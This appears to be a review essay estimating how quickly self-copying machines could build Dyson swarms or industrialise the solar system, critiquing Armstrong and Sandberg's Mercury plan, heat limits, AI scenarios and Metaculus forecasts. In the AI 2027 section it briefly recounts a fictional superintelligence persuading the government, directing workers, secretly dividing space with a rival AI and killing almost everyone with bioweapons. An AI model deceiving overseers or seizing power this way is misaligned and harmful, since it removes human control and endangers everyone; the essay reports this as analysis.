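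The rock-eating case is closest to conditions on a moon or asteroid. Unlike living matter, ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so the replicators need sunlight. Once they cover the ground, faster copying no longer helps. Over 2.6 years they would convert only about the top centimetre of Earth's land.

Rock also contains too little carbon for many designs. The molecular machine parts Freitas examined are 20% to 58% carbon, while Earth's crust is only 0.03% carbon, so making one kilogram of these parts would take at least 600 to 1,800 kilograms of rock. He suggests that replicators could use silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen instead. Some asteroids are also much richer in carbon than Earth's crust.

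### What this implies for the solar system

In open space, machines could spread out to collect more sunlight and lose more heat, but the same energy figures still limit how fast they can copy themselves. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds uses 100 kilowatts per kilogram of its mass. Near Earth's orbit, supplying that would take about 245 square metres of solar collectors with 30% efficiency. The machine and its collector together would therefore have to be a film that weighs about four grams per square metre, 25 times lighter than Binder's. At 100 grams per square metre, a copy would take about seven hours, and at 10 kilograms per square metre, a month.

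A film that thin could radiate its own waste heat. Solid machinery that ran just as fast would need about 110 square metres of radiator per kilogram to stay at 27°C. Binder, writing about Earth, also thinks nanotechnology would still double in weeks if it had to store power and send it over long distances. If every machine used its power when and where it was generated, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for energy production.

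Travel time also limits growth. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, the 44 doublings from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would in theory take 12 hours. But at a steady 100 kilometres a second, about six times the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a spacecraft from Earth would take about a month to reach the asteroid belt and 17 months to reach Neptune. Industry could stay close to the Sun, where light is strongest, but it would need a nearby source of material, and waste heat also limits how fast machines could take apart a planet such as Mercury.

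None of the fast figures in this literature covers all of these steps. According to Baum, Drexler expected in his 1986 book that assemblers would make it possible to colonise the solar system, but the 1,000-second figure covers only copying. Davidson and Hadshar estimate only how fast the number of robots could double. One reader of their note suspected that a superintelligence could start nanotechnology in a few days with one laboratory, which would make the start-up delay very short, but gave no calculation. There seems to be no published calculation showing that nanotechnology would let AI capture the solar system's resources within days, weeks or months.

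Capturing a large share of the Sun's light within days looks implausible even if machines can copy themselves in minutes, because spacecraft would have to travel far faster than 100 kilometres a second. Capturing it within months is harder to rule out, but would require very light machines, efficient chemistry and a supply of material close to the Sun. Those months would be counted from when somebody first had a working assembler.

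## Design studies of planet disassembly and Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm needs a great deal of material close to the Sun, and the best-known plan gets it by taking apart all of Mercury, the closest planet. Two Oxford researchers, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that automated machines could do this in about 31 years. The six hours in the title are the longest time a finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. The researchers wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached Earth, which makes the absence of aliens more puzzling.

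Only the March 2013 preprint sets out the Mercury plan in detail, because the published version cuts the launch section to one paragraph. Armstrong and Sandberg count their 31 years from the day the first solar panels start work on Mercury, not from AGI, so the figure excludes the whole start-up delay. They consider AI and self-copying machines plausible at some point in the next few millennia. Epoch AI calls the paper a striking example of exploratory engineering, though one without explicit assumptions about AI.

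### The feedback loop

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and electromagnetic launchers (mass drivers) that throw material off the planet. Factories turn half of this material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to launch more material.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight hitting a collector reaches Mercury as usable energy. They assume that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and that the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost. They allow five years for turning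 the launched material into working collectors.

On these assumptions, the last of Mercury's material leaves the planet after 31 years and 85 days. Most of it leaves in the last four years, and Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance and has rebuilt the model, estimates the share at 99%. Processing the final batch takes another five years, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years.

A square kilometre of solar panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun would deliver about 3 gigawatts in daylight, and a tenth of that is enough to launch a million tonnes of rock a year. The seed has to be larger than the panels alone, because it must also include machinery that can dig up and launch rock at that rate from the first day.

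### Five years is a delay, not a doubling time

The five years can't be the paper's doubling time, though people who discuss the paper online, including Stone, often describe it that way. Thirty-one years would then allow only about six doublings, enough to grow from one square kilometre of collectors to about 75. Covering the whole sphere takes 55 doublings.

The five years are the delay between launching material and getting a collector from it. During that time, the collectors already in orbit keep powering launches of more material. Each square metre of collector supplies about 300 watts for lifting. A new square metre requires 7.8 kilograms of rock, since half is waste, and lifting that rock takes 71 megajoules. A collector therefore supplies enough energy to launch the material for another of the same size in about 2.7 days, and for more than 600 in five years.

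The equation for machines in transit to Ceres applies here too, because today's collectors come from material launched when the stock was smaller. With payback time τ, delay L and growth rate g, it becomes

gτ = e^(−gL)

With a payback time of 2.7 days and a delay of five years, the growth rate g is about 98% a year and the stock doubles roughly every eight months. Lifting each kilogram takes less energy as the planet shrinks, but using the average energy per kilogram instead of the initial value shortens the doubling time only slightly.

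Starting from one square kilometre, the equation gives 33 to 36 years to launch all of Mercury, fairly close to Armstrong and Sandberg's 31. Stone's figure of 99% of the planet launched in the last four years implies a doubling time of about seven months. If the doubling time were five years, only 43% would be launched in the last four.

The misreading leads people to expect the wrong effect from faster machines. One commenter reasoned that cutting a five-year doubling time to six months would cut 30 years to three. But the five years is a delay, and cutting it to six months would leave about six years. The table applies the equation to other values. All the results are derived and ignore limits on heat.

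| Payback time | Delay | Doubling time | Time to launch all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 5 years | 8 months | 36 years |
| 2.7 days | 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 2.7 days | 1 month | 12 days | 1.7 years |
| 27 days | 5 years | 13 months | 59 years |
| 4 months | 5 years | 21 months | 93 years |

The delay matters far more than the payback time. Making the collectors' payback time ten times longer adds 23 years, while cutting the delay from five years to one removes 26. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious round number and did not derive it from any factory design. An economy with advanced AI and abundant robots might have a much shorter delay, and the delay determines whether the job takes decades or a few years.

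### The missing factories

Stone objects that the plan does not account for refining material or building infrastructure. The objection about refining seems too harsh. Nine-tenths of the energy delivered to Mercury is available for processing and losses, or about 160 megajoules per kilogram of finished collector. Binder's thin solar film takes about 40 megajoules per kilogram to make, so the allowance looks adequate for sheets of iron.

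The model omits the refineries, mass drivers, robots and chip plants, which must also multiply more than a trillionfold. The collectors have a payback time of days because they are thin sheets in very strong sunlight, and heavy machinery is unlikely to match that. If the collectors and factories together had the four-month payback time of Metzger and colleagues' first lunar equipment, and the five-year delay stayed the same, taking Mercury apart would take about 93 years (last row of the table). This estimate is rough, since factories built on site would start work sooner than collectors do.

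Sandberg has since said that his main headache is working out how many of each machine to build at each moment, a related problem that also appears in Binder's toy economy. He said he would love to model this in more detail.

### Where the 174 years came from

Press articles sometimes give a much longer time. Felton (2024), in *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm*, writes that dismantling Mercury could take 174 years "according to Forbes". The number comes from a 2012 Forbes column by Alex Knapp about an early description of Armstrong's plan. The astronomer Phil Plait told Knapp that dismantling Mercury would need 2×10³⁰ joules, and Knapp calculated that a complete swarm would take 174 years to recover that much energy (quoted in Vice's *Forget Wimpy Plans and NIMBYs, Let's Solve the Energy Crisis*).

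The 174 years are the time needed to recover the energy used, as Boyle correctly reported in *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy*, not an estimate of construction time. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) criticized Knapp for treating the energy budget as if all the energy had to be supplied in advance. In Armstrong's plan, the growing swarm supplies energy as construction proceeds.

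The number is also wrong as a payback time. The Sun puts out 2×10³⁰ joules in about an hour and a half. Knapp's answer is a million times too long, most likely because he confused square kilometres with square metres. His figure of 120 trillion years for the swarm's earliest stage fits this guess. It corresponds to a supply of about 530 watts, roughly what one square metre of panels might deliver, but the plan starts with a square kilometre.

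In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson imagined taking Jupiter apart to build a habitable shell two or three metres thick, and put the energy needed at 800 years of the Sun's output. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) cites that figure and concludes that construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years. That conclusion doesn't apply to Mercury, because taking it apart would need about 80 minutes of solar output, whereas centuries would be about right for a giant planet.

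### Can Mercury take the heat?

The Sun emits more than enough power for the plan, but the plan delivers a lot of it to one small planet, Mercury. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that delivering so much would break the second law of thermodynamics. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target hotter than the source of the light, so they can't deliver more power to each square metre of Mercury than leaves each square metre of the Sun. The preprint does mention large mirrors that concentrate sunlight.

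The principle is correct, but the critic greatly overestimated how much wider the Sun is than Mercury, and so put the limit at 10¹⁵ watts. The correct limit is nearly 5×10²¹ watts. The plan eventually uses about 10²⁴ watts, about 200 times more than mirrors alone could supply.

Sandberg replied that solar cells or heat engines in orbit would turn sunlight into electricity and send it to Mercury, perhaps as microwaves, instead of heating the planet with mirrors. This answers the objection because the limit applies to heat and light from a hot source, while electricity can heat things far beyond the temperature of the Sun. To produce the electricity, the orbiting machines must shed most of the energy they collect into cold space.

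The critic then raised a harder objection, that much of the energy would end up as heat on Mercury whatever form it arrived in, and the equipment there would melt. Armstrong and Sandberg had mentioned only a concern about cooling the planet's core. Sandberg accepted that removing waste heat is not trivial and might slow mining that is too concentrated.

thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, works out how much. If all the Sun's power reached Mercury and became heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. This overstates the problem a little. Because of the five-year delay, less than 1% of the swarm is working when the last of Mercury leaves, and 10²⁴ watts would heat the surface to about 22,000 kelvin. But the material with the highest known melting point melts at around 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000.

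A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a cooler surface radiates much less. The next table shows how long it would take to lift all of Mercury if the surface stayed at a fixed temperature. The middle column uses thequantummilkman's assumption that half the energy used on the planet lifts material and the other half becomes heat. The other two columns are calculated in the same way.

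| Surface temperature | 90% of energy does the lifting | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 1,500 years | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 94 years | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 19 years | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 6 years | 53 years | 480 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg's 10% belongs in the last column only if all the processing happens on the planet. Moving the refineries into orbit would help a lot, and so would very efficient mass drivers. Even so, machines that work at 1,000 kelvin, already a severe temperature for motors and electronics, would need at least 1,500 years to remove the whole planet, however short their doubling time. According to thequantummilkman's estimate, growth would reach the heat limit about two decades after the start.

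The essay considers several ways around the limit and presents most as unlikely to work. Storing heat in Mercury's interior would fail because rock conducts heat too slowly, and at full solar power, even perfectly evenly spread heat would melt the whole planet within hours. Antimatter explosions could throw off rock without leaving machinery behind to melt, so the surface could cool from a very high temperature between blasts. Another idea is to boil the planet with mirrors instead of using machinery. At 97,000 kelvin, an average iron atom moves at 6 kilometres a second, fast enough to escape Mercury, but the vapour would still have to be captured, and supplying the power would take a nearly complete swarm.

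### A much lighter swarm

The simplest solution is to leave most of Mercury in place. Armstrong and Sandberg arrived at a collector thickness of half a millimetre of iron by dividing the available mass by the area to be covered, but they expected real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. The film for a complete swarm would weigh about 3×10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of the planet's mass. If the surface were at 2,000 kelvin and half the energy went into lifting, machines could launch the material for the film in about three years, including the half of the material that would be wasted. Launching the struts would take additional time.

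*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives a minimum of 0.8 grams per square metre for the sheets in a swarm, because sunlight would push a lighter sheet away from the Sun harder than gravity pulls it back. A full swarm of such sheets at Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2×10²⁰ kilograms. Kurzgesagt, a maker of science videos, allows a hundred quintillion tons (10²³ kilograms) for its swarm, about 500 times as much.

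Sandberg now prefers such foil and says it would need only the biggest asteroids. The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4×10²¹ kilograms, enough for several swarms of foil but far too little for the original half-millimetre sheets. Asteroids also avoid most of the heat problem. The energy needed to take a body apart rises with the fifth power of its radius, while the area that can radiate heat rises only with the square, so the time needed at a given temperature rises with the cube. A body a tenth as wide as Mercury and equally dense would take ten months, compared with 850 years for Mercury. But sunlight in the belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so less power would be available unless collectors nearer the Sun beamed it outwards.

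Lighter collectors would speed up growth, but less than proportionally. If Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors were 500 times lighter, the payback time would drop from 2.7 days to about eight minutes. With the same five-year delay, the doubling time would still be four months, and launching all the material from Mercury would take about 15 years.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes a carbon tether weighing 6×10¹⁸ kilograms, made by self-copying drones on the asteroid Ceres. The drones start with a capacity of one tonne a year, double it every year, and finish in about 50 years. The arithmetic is roughly right (52 years would be closer), but the paper assumes the one-year doubling time, so its estimate is not evidence of how fast such machines could multiply.

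### A swarm around Mars

A design published in 2022 would also take about fifty years to complete, though its goal is far smaller. It would put 5.5 billion satellites in orbit around Mars, each weighing about 290 kilograms and carrying a mirror 20 metres wide. The mirrors would reflect sunlight to stations on Mars, which would generate electricity and beam it to Earth. The swarm would supply 18.35 terawatts, humanity's total energy use in 2019. Construction could start by 2040, and the swarm could reach full power by about 2090.

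Its designers preferred Mars to Mercury partly because it is easier to reach. A direct flight into orbit around Mercury requires a spacecraft to change its speed by about 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. The BepiColombo spacecraft saved fuel by taking a seven-year route to Mercury with nine planetary flybys, while NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter reached Mars in seven months. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has the same difficulty, since its heavy seed has to reach Mercury before the 31 years begin.

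The Mars swarm would supply 18.35 terawatts, roughly the starting point for the 44 doublings to a full Dyson swarm. The paper's abstract obscures this by describing the swarm's efficiency as 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output. Those percentages are calculated as the share of the energy hitting the mirrors that reaches Earth. Capturing 0.74% of the Sun's output would yield about 150 billion times as much power as the design would.

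The fifty-year estimate also depends mostly on how quickly mass drivers are assumed to be added, rather than on how fast machines could copy themselves. The designers allow four years to set up a base with robots and some astronauts, then simulate the growth of the swarm. Each mass driver launches one satellite every five seconds, and the number of mass drivers rises by only one a year. Even if every mass driver ran constantly from the first day, 5.5 billion launches would take about 42 years. The designers acknowledge that the number of mass drivers could grow much faster. An economy of robots that build mass drivers would not need to stop at one a year, so the estimate is a poor guide to the time needed after AGI.

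### Stone's estimate

Stone gives one of the few estimates of when a Dyson swarm could be built that takes AI into account. He thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, and would take between 20 and 60 years. These ranges imply completion between 2055 and 2120. He does not estimate the delay between the arrival of transformative AI and the start of construction, so the total time from AI to a completed swarm is that delay plus 20 to 60 years.

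He reached the range by changing Armstrong and Sandberg's model. He expects builders to mine metallic and rocky asteroids because he considers taking Mercury apart unlikely. He also tried orbits closer to the Sun, added the resources needed for refining, and varied the time needed to build each collector. He has not published the model, partly because it is unfinished and partly because he worries about the effects of showing that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people thought. When a reader asked where the confidence came from, he agreed that the range was poorly justified and described it as his subjective opinion.

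Some of his figures are consistent with the delay equation. He says collectors multiply about 80-fold in the first four years of the feedback loop, which implies an average doubling time of seven or eight months. In his example, a country that noticed a rival's $500 million project after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. He also points out that a swarm at 0.1% of full size is at least 80% of the way through construction, since only ten doublings remain. Choosing a smaller milestone would therefore not bring his dates forward much.

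The same reader thought 20 years was too long. A colony of machines that starts at 10⁹ kilograms and doubles every month would reach the mass of Mercury, roughly 10²³ kilograms, after 46 or 47 doublings, or about four years. Stone replied that five years to build a collector was indeed extremely conservative for a world with AGI, and that days or weeks seemed possible. He suspected that the limit might instead be a shortage, perhaps of a rare material for onboard computers or of argon for ion thrusters.

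In theory, Binder's solar power system doubles in 16 days, so energy alone does not rule out monthly doublings. Heat makes the four-year figure for Mercury impossible unless the launchers can work at more than 4,000 kelvin. The reader acknowledged leaving heat out of the calculation and suggested mining many cold asteroids instead. The whole asteroid belt has about 2% of the mass the reader assumed, so using all of it would take five or six fewer doublings and still provide more than enough material for a swarm of foil.

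The starting colony is the more doubtful part. Delivering a million tonnes of machinery would take 10,000 landings of 100 tonnes each. Growing it from a single 100-tonne seed would take 13 more doublings, which adds only about a year if the seed can also double every month. A seed that small would need nearly full closure almost from the start, and no published design for one comes close to doubling every month.

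## AI scenarios and statements by futurists and space company leaders

Several people who write about AI expect machines to double in number every month within a few years of superintelligence, though no published factory design comes close to that rate. Some of them present this in dated scenarios. The best known is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Another writer's scenario runs to 2040 and moves more slowly. Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman have given their expectations in essays and interviews.

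The intervals for the three scenario endings below come from subtracting one date in the story from another. Cotra and Shulman stated theirs directly.

| Source | Starting point | Event | Years between | Calculation behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Superintelligence, December 2027 | Robots spread through the solar system from 2030; trillions of tons of satellites orbit the Sun by 2035 | 2 to 3; about 7 | Only for growth on Earth |
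| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Superhuman AI in government use, mid-2028 | People begin settling the solar system, about 2030 | About 2 | None |
| Scenario to 2040 | AI superhuman in some fields, about 2030 | Self-copying factories on Mars by 2037, covering the planet by 2055 | About 7; about 25 | A reader's rough check |
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | A large population of superhuman AIs | Invention of near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology | 1 to 2 | None |
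| *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* | Robots that double every month | Robots on the Moon and all the asteroids | About 1 | For the doubling time |

### AI 2027

In the race ending, a superintelligence persuades the American government to let it build factories in special economic zones with few regulations. It directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots move out into the solar system.

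In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which people stay in charge, American and Chinese AIs secretly divide the resources of space between them in July 2028, and "the rockets start launching" two years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by a co-author, likewise has humanity starting to colonise space at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

The scenario gives reasons for its growth rates but not for its space dates. It notes that the world economy doubles about every 20 years, while a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. A robot economy run by superintelligence might therefore copy itself in under a year, and eventually in weeks, as some plants and insects do. The car factory is a weak comparison because suppliers elsewhere make its steel, chips and machine tools. The writers also say they broadly agree with Forethought's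 estimate of an industrial explosion, so their one-year doubling time is little independent support for that estimate.

They describe growth in the story as speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about eight months. At that rate, a space industry would grow about 180-fold in five years. To have two trillion tons in orbit around the Sun by 2035, it would need to start with about 11 billion tons in 2030, or 110 million rocket loads of 100 tons each. If it started with only 100 tons, it would have to double about every eight weeks.

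The scenario could still work, because its robot economy on Earth is enormous by 2030 and could send far more than one seed. Electromagnetic launchers on the Moon or an asteroid could also put many times their own weight into orbit. But the satellites require either much faster growth in space than the scenario describes on Earth or a huge fleet of rockets, and it mentions neither.

Two trillion tons is also far short of a complete Dyson swarm, which would weigh about 100,000 times as much, or another 17 doublings, even if it were made of the lightest possible foil. Two trillion tons of that foil would still intercept about 200 million times as much power as humanity uses today.

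In the scenario's fastest case, an artificial alga doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Shulman said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that most of the open ocean is effectively a desert because nutrients sink out of the sunlight. He thinks large growth there would need equipment such as floating platforms to supply nutrients. Building those platforms would take longer than growing the algae, which is a reason to doubt the two-month figure.

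In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expects superintelligence to learn to control robots very quickly, so that making enough robots becomes the harder problem. He said a company could convert car factories, as governments did in wartime, and use unskilled workers until the robots took over. Based on how fast grass and algae grow, he puts the upper bound on growth at a doubling every few weeks, or possibly every few hours, but he expects growth to start much more slowly.

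Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and his median for AGI was 2029 in the September interview. These later dates don't by themselves lengthen the interval between superintelligence and space industry, because the robots and rockets can arrive later by the same amount. The writers also thought AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe, but they give no such range for the years between superintelligence and the first satellites around the Sun.

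### A slower scenario

In the scenario that runs to 2040, AI is far ahead of people in mathematics and coding by about 2030, but still roughly human-level at long projects with vague goals. Manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. By 2037, American and Chinese factories are copying themselves across Mars and sending out probes to claim other planets. Each country launches high-speed projectiles at the other's uninhabited Martian factories, and AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system before the projectiles arrive.

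A reader checked the claim that factories would cover Mars by 2055. Mars has a surface area of about 55 million square miles, so factories that started with one square mile would need about 25 doublings to cover it. The reader thought a doubling time of about a year was realistic for technology slightly better than today's, which would make the date reasonable.

The scenario's figures for Earth suggest an earlier date. Its robot workforce grows from the equivalent of 600 billion human workers in 2039 to 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling about every four months. At that rate, one square mile of factories in 2037 would cover Mars by about 2046. Weaker sunlight and a shortage of imported parts could account for the nine-year difference, though this explanation isn't in the scenario.

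The same reader expected much faster growth, with a robot economy growing about as fast as grass within a year or two, because superhuman AIs should invent superhuman industrial technology. The writer replied that AI keeps improving in the story but still has to run expensive experiments, and that by then almost nothing is limited by a lack of intelligence.

Both scenarios assume very capable AI and reach doubling times of under a year. They differ on whether further intelligence would keep shortening the doubling time or be limited by experiments, materials and construction, which it can't speed up much. This disagreement probably explains most of the gap between them.

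### Shulman's arithmetic

Shulman's interviews contain more calculation than either scenario. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he estimated by weight that a converted car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. That is about 80 times the rate in AI 2027 at the end of 2028.

Shulman then estimated how soon the robots could pay for more robots, using the same kind of payback calculation as Davidson and Hadshar. A $50,000 robot would earn back its price within months, but new factories would have to pay for themselves in about one year instead of ten, which raises capital costs about tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the end of human wages to cut costs by at least as much. He concluded that the doubling time would fall below a year and then to months.

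The first tenfold change follows from the arithmetic, while the second is a judgement about how much AI could improve manufacturing. If costs fell only threefold, the payback time would be more than three times as long. Shulman thought machines could eventually go beyond biology, but he left out molecular nanotechnology because he could reach similar conclusions without it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that the best thin-film solar panels, in very sunny places, take about eight months to produce the energy used to make them. He thought another tenfold improvement was within physical limits, and that energy production could then double about once a month, even after accounting for new factories. Binder's later design for a solar power system, which could in theory double in 16 days, supports the energy part of this argument but is much weaker evidence about chips, vehicles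 and robots.

Shulman used the monthly doubling time to show how much a one-year lead might matter. Twelve doublings multiply an industry 4,096-fold, so by the time a rival had the same technology, the leader's robots might already be on the Moon and "all the asteroids".

A 100-tonne seed would grow to about 410,000 tonnes in that time. Astronomers know of more than a million asteroids, so each would get less than half a tonne of machinery, which is too little for any published seed factory design. The most fuel-efficient trip to Ceres takes 15 months. A one-year lead could therefore be enough only if Earth sent far more than one seed, on fast ships.

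Waste heat would also limit growth on Earth. At one doubling a month, energy use would rise from today's level to Shulman's limit in about nine months, so the last three of the 12 doublings would have to happen off Earth.

Like Davidson, Shulman is concerned that early claims could outlast a lead in technology, which could happen without reaching every asteroid. He doubts that the Outer Space Treaty would prevent this unless it actually blocked industrial expansion.

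Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room for waste heat as Earth. Using all of it would take 31 more doublings, or about two and a half years at one doubling a month. Shulman does not give this interval, and it excludes the time needed to develop the machines and move them into place.

He also suggests that some industry could leave Earth before heat makes it necessary. Computing uses a lot of energy, but its results can travel back by radio. A rich society might prefer to put its computers in orbit and leave deserts and oceans undisturbed.

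### Cotra's year or two

Cotra's prediction has the shortest interval of any here except Shulman's, but it concerns inventions, so a working nanotechnology laboratory would satisfy it even with no factories in space. Near-light-speed spacecraft are more demanding, since accelerating one tonne to 90% of the speed of light takes at least 1.2×10²⁰ joules, more than two months of humanity's present energy use. An AI civilisation could design such a craft long before it had the energy to launch many.

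In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, Cotra described a range of views about how AI will affect the physical world. At one extreme, AI suddenly becomes vastly smarter than people and almost immediately invents nanotechnology and probes that travel close to the speed of light. Her own estimate of a year or two is only slightly slower.

In January 2026, she had already proposed a milestone more relevant to industry, "self-sufficient AI", in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died, which means running the mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories by itself. A space industry that no longer needs Earth would have to meet the same standard with fewer suppliers.

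Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within the next ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years away. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people. This is one of the few direct estimates of the time between capable AI and capable robots.

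Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable ones. He bases his view on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. The robots worked well and the company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere.

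Cotra thinks current robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Factories are already producing thousands of these robots, and if she is right, better AI could make the existing designs useful very quickly. She acknowledges that limited touch and dexterity might matter more.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if every semiconductor worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

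Lee's case is weaker where it relies on pavement robots. He says himself that their profit margins are thin, whereas companies would gain enormously from building more chip plants. His point about repairs is stronger, especially for space. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow is expensive on Earth, but on an asteroid it is useless unless another robot can fix it. Chip-making knowledge matters less at first, because an early space industry could import its chips.

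### Kurzweil, Moravec, Musk and Bezos

Older predictions put more time between human-level AI and the largest changes. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid technological change, in 2045. He expected intelligence to spread beyond Earth afterwards, so the 16 years between his two dates are not an estimate of the time to large-scale space industry. Moravec, whose scale of robot intelligence Metzger and colleagues borrowed, expected human-level reasoning by 2050 and imagined fully automated companies moving into space after that.

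Heads of space companies usually count from today and do not make their dates depend on AGI. They sell launches, so they benefit when investors and governments expect rapid growth. Elon Musk said in 2017 that SpaceX aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, but neither landing took place. In February 2026 he said the company had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars.

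Jeff Bezos, founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, predicted in October 2025 that companies would build gigawatt-scale data centres in space within 10 to 20 years. One gigawatt is about 1/20,000 of humanity's energy use. Blue Origin announced its New Glenn rocket in 2016 and planned to fly it by 2020, but it took about twice as long, first flying in January 2025.

These delays happened at companies that rely on human engineers, so they are poor evidence about how long the same work would take with advanced AI. They show that even experienced rocket builders underestimate development times. Musk's lunar city is the closest of these plans to space industry in the solar system, because SpaceX wants robots to build factories there. But "self-growing" could describe anything from a base that adds rooms with imported equipment to a factory that copies itself, and only the factory would start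 the doublings.

### How much a scenario can prove

AI 2027 includes the race ending because it seemed the most plausible continuation, but says it is "not particularly attached" to that ending. It tells a concrete story because an abstract claim that superintelligence would find a way can hide gaps. Dates and quantities make those gaps easier to find, as in the calculations for Mars and for the trillions of tons of satellites. A scenario that passes such checks shows that its events could happen in that order.

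A scenario does not show how likely its events are. The race ending of "AI 2027" requires superintelligence by the end of 2027, governments that waive their rules, factories that switch to robots within months, a deal between American and Chinese AIs, and machines that work in space almost immediately. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about one in three. Large-scale space industry could also develop in many other ways, so its overall probability could be higher than that of any one scenario.

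AI 2027 includes two of these routes. Humans lose control in one ending and keep it in the other, but expansion into space begins around 2030 in both. The two endings are not independent evidence for that date, because the same team wrote both and assumed in each that superintelligence would make robots and rockets quickly.

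## Forecasting platforms, bets and stated probabilities

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, hosts the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024). In November 2025, the combined forecast of 46 people was 0.3%. This is low considering that Stone's 20 to 60 years of construction would only need to have started.

The question is one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024). By default, forecasters assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. This rules out futures in which AI kills everyone and then expands into space, a more extreme version of AI 2027's race ending. The table gives some related forecasts from the series, with ranges in brackets. The GDP figure dates from 2026 and the others from November 2025.

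| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% | 46 |
| Another spacecraft has overtaken Voyager 1 as the farthest from Earth | 0.8% | 40 |
| Fusion provides more than 10% of the world's energy | 20% | 66 |
| Humanity's yearly energy use | 422,000 TWh (243,000 to 967,000) | 28 |
| Average yearly growth of world GDP | 7.4% (3.4% to 11.6%) | 35 |

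The median forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) is a little over twice the roughly 180,000 terawatt-hours that humanity used in 2022. This is close to the growth in Binder's model, in which electricity output takes about four years to double once robots can do every job. The Dyson swarm forecast is therefore compatible with the early years of an industrial explosion on Earth.

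The forecasts don't fit together well, though. Growth of 7.4% a year would raise world output by 43% in five years, while energy use would roughly double, even though energy use has grown more slowly than output in recent decades. A rush to build data centres could reverse that, but it seems more likely that different people answered the two questions without comparing them. The fusion forecast is also surprisingly high. A tenth of today's energy use is more than twice what nuclear power supplies, and fusion supplies nothing yet.

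The mismatch is worse once superintelligence is included. In 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in September 2027, superintelligence 28 months after that, and the first fully general AI in November 2030. Adding the first two medians, which is only a rough guide, puts superintelligence at about January 2030, ten months before general AI. Together, the site's forecasts imply five years of superintelligence with almost no chance that anyone starts a Dyson swarm. The more likely explanation is that nobody reconciled the numbers, since 357 people forecast superintelligence and 46 forecast the swarm, but they could also reflect a considered view about how slowly intelligence turns into industry.

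### Why 0.3% is weak evidence

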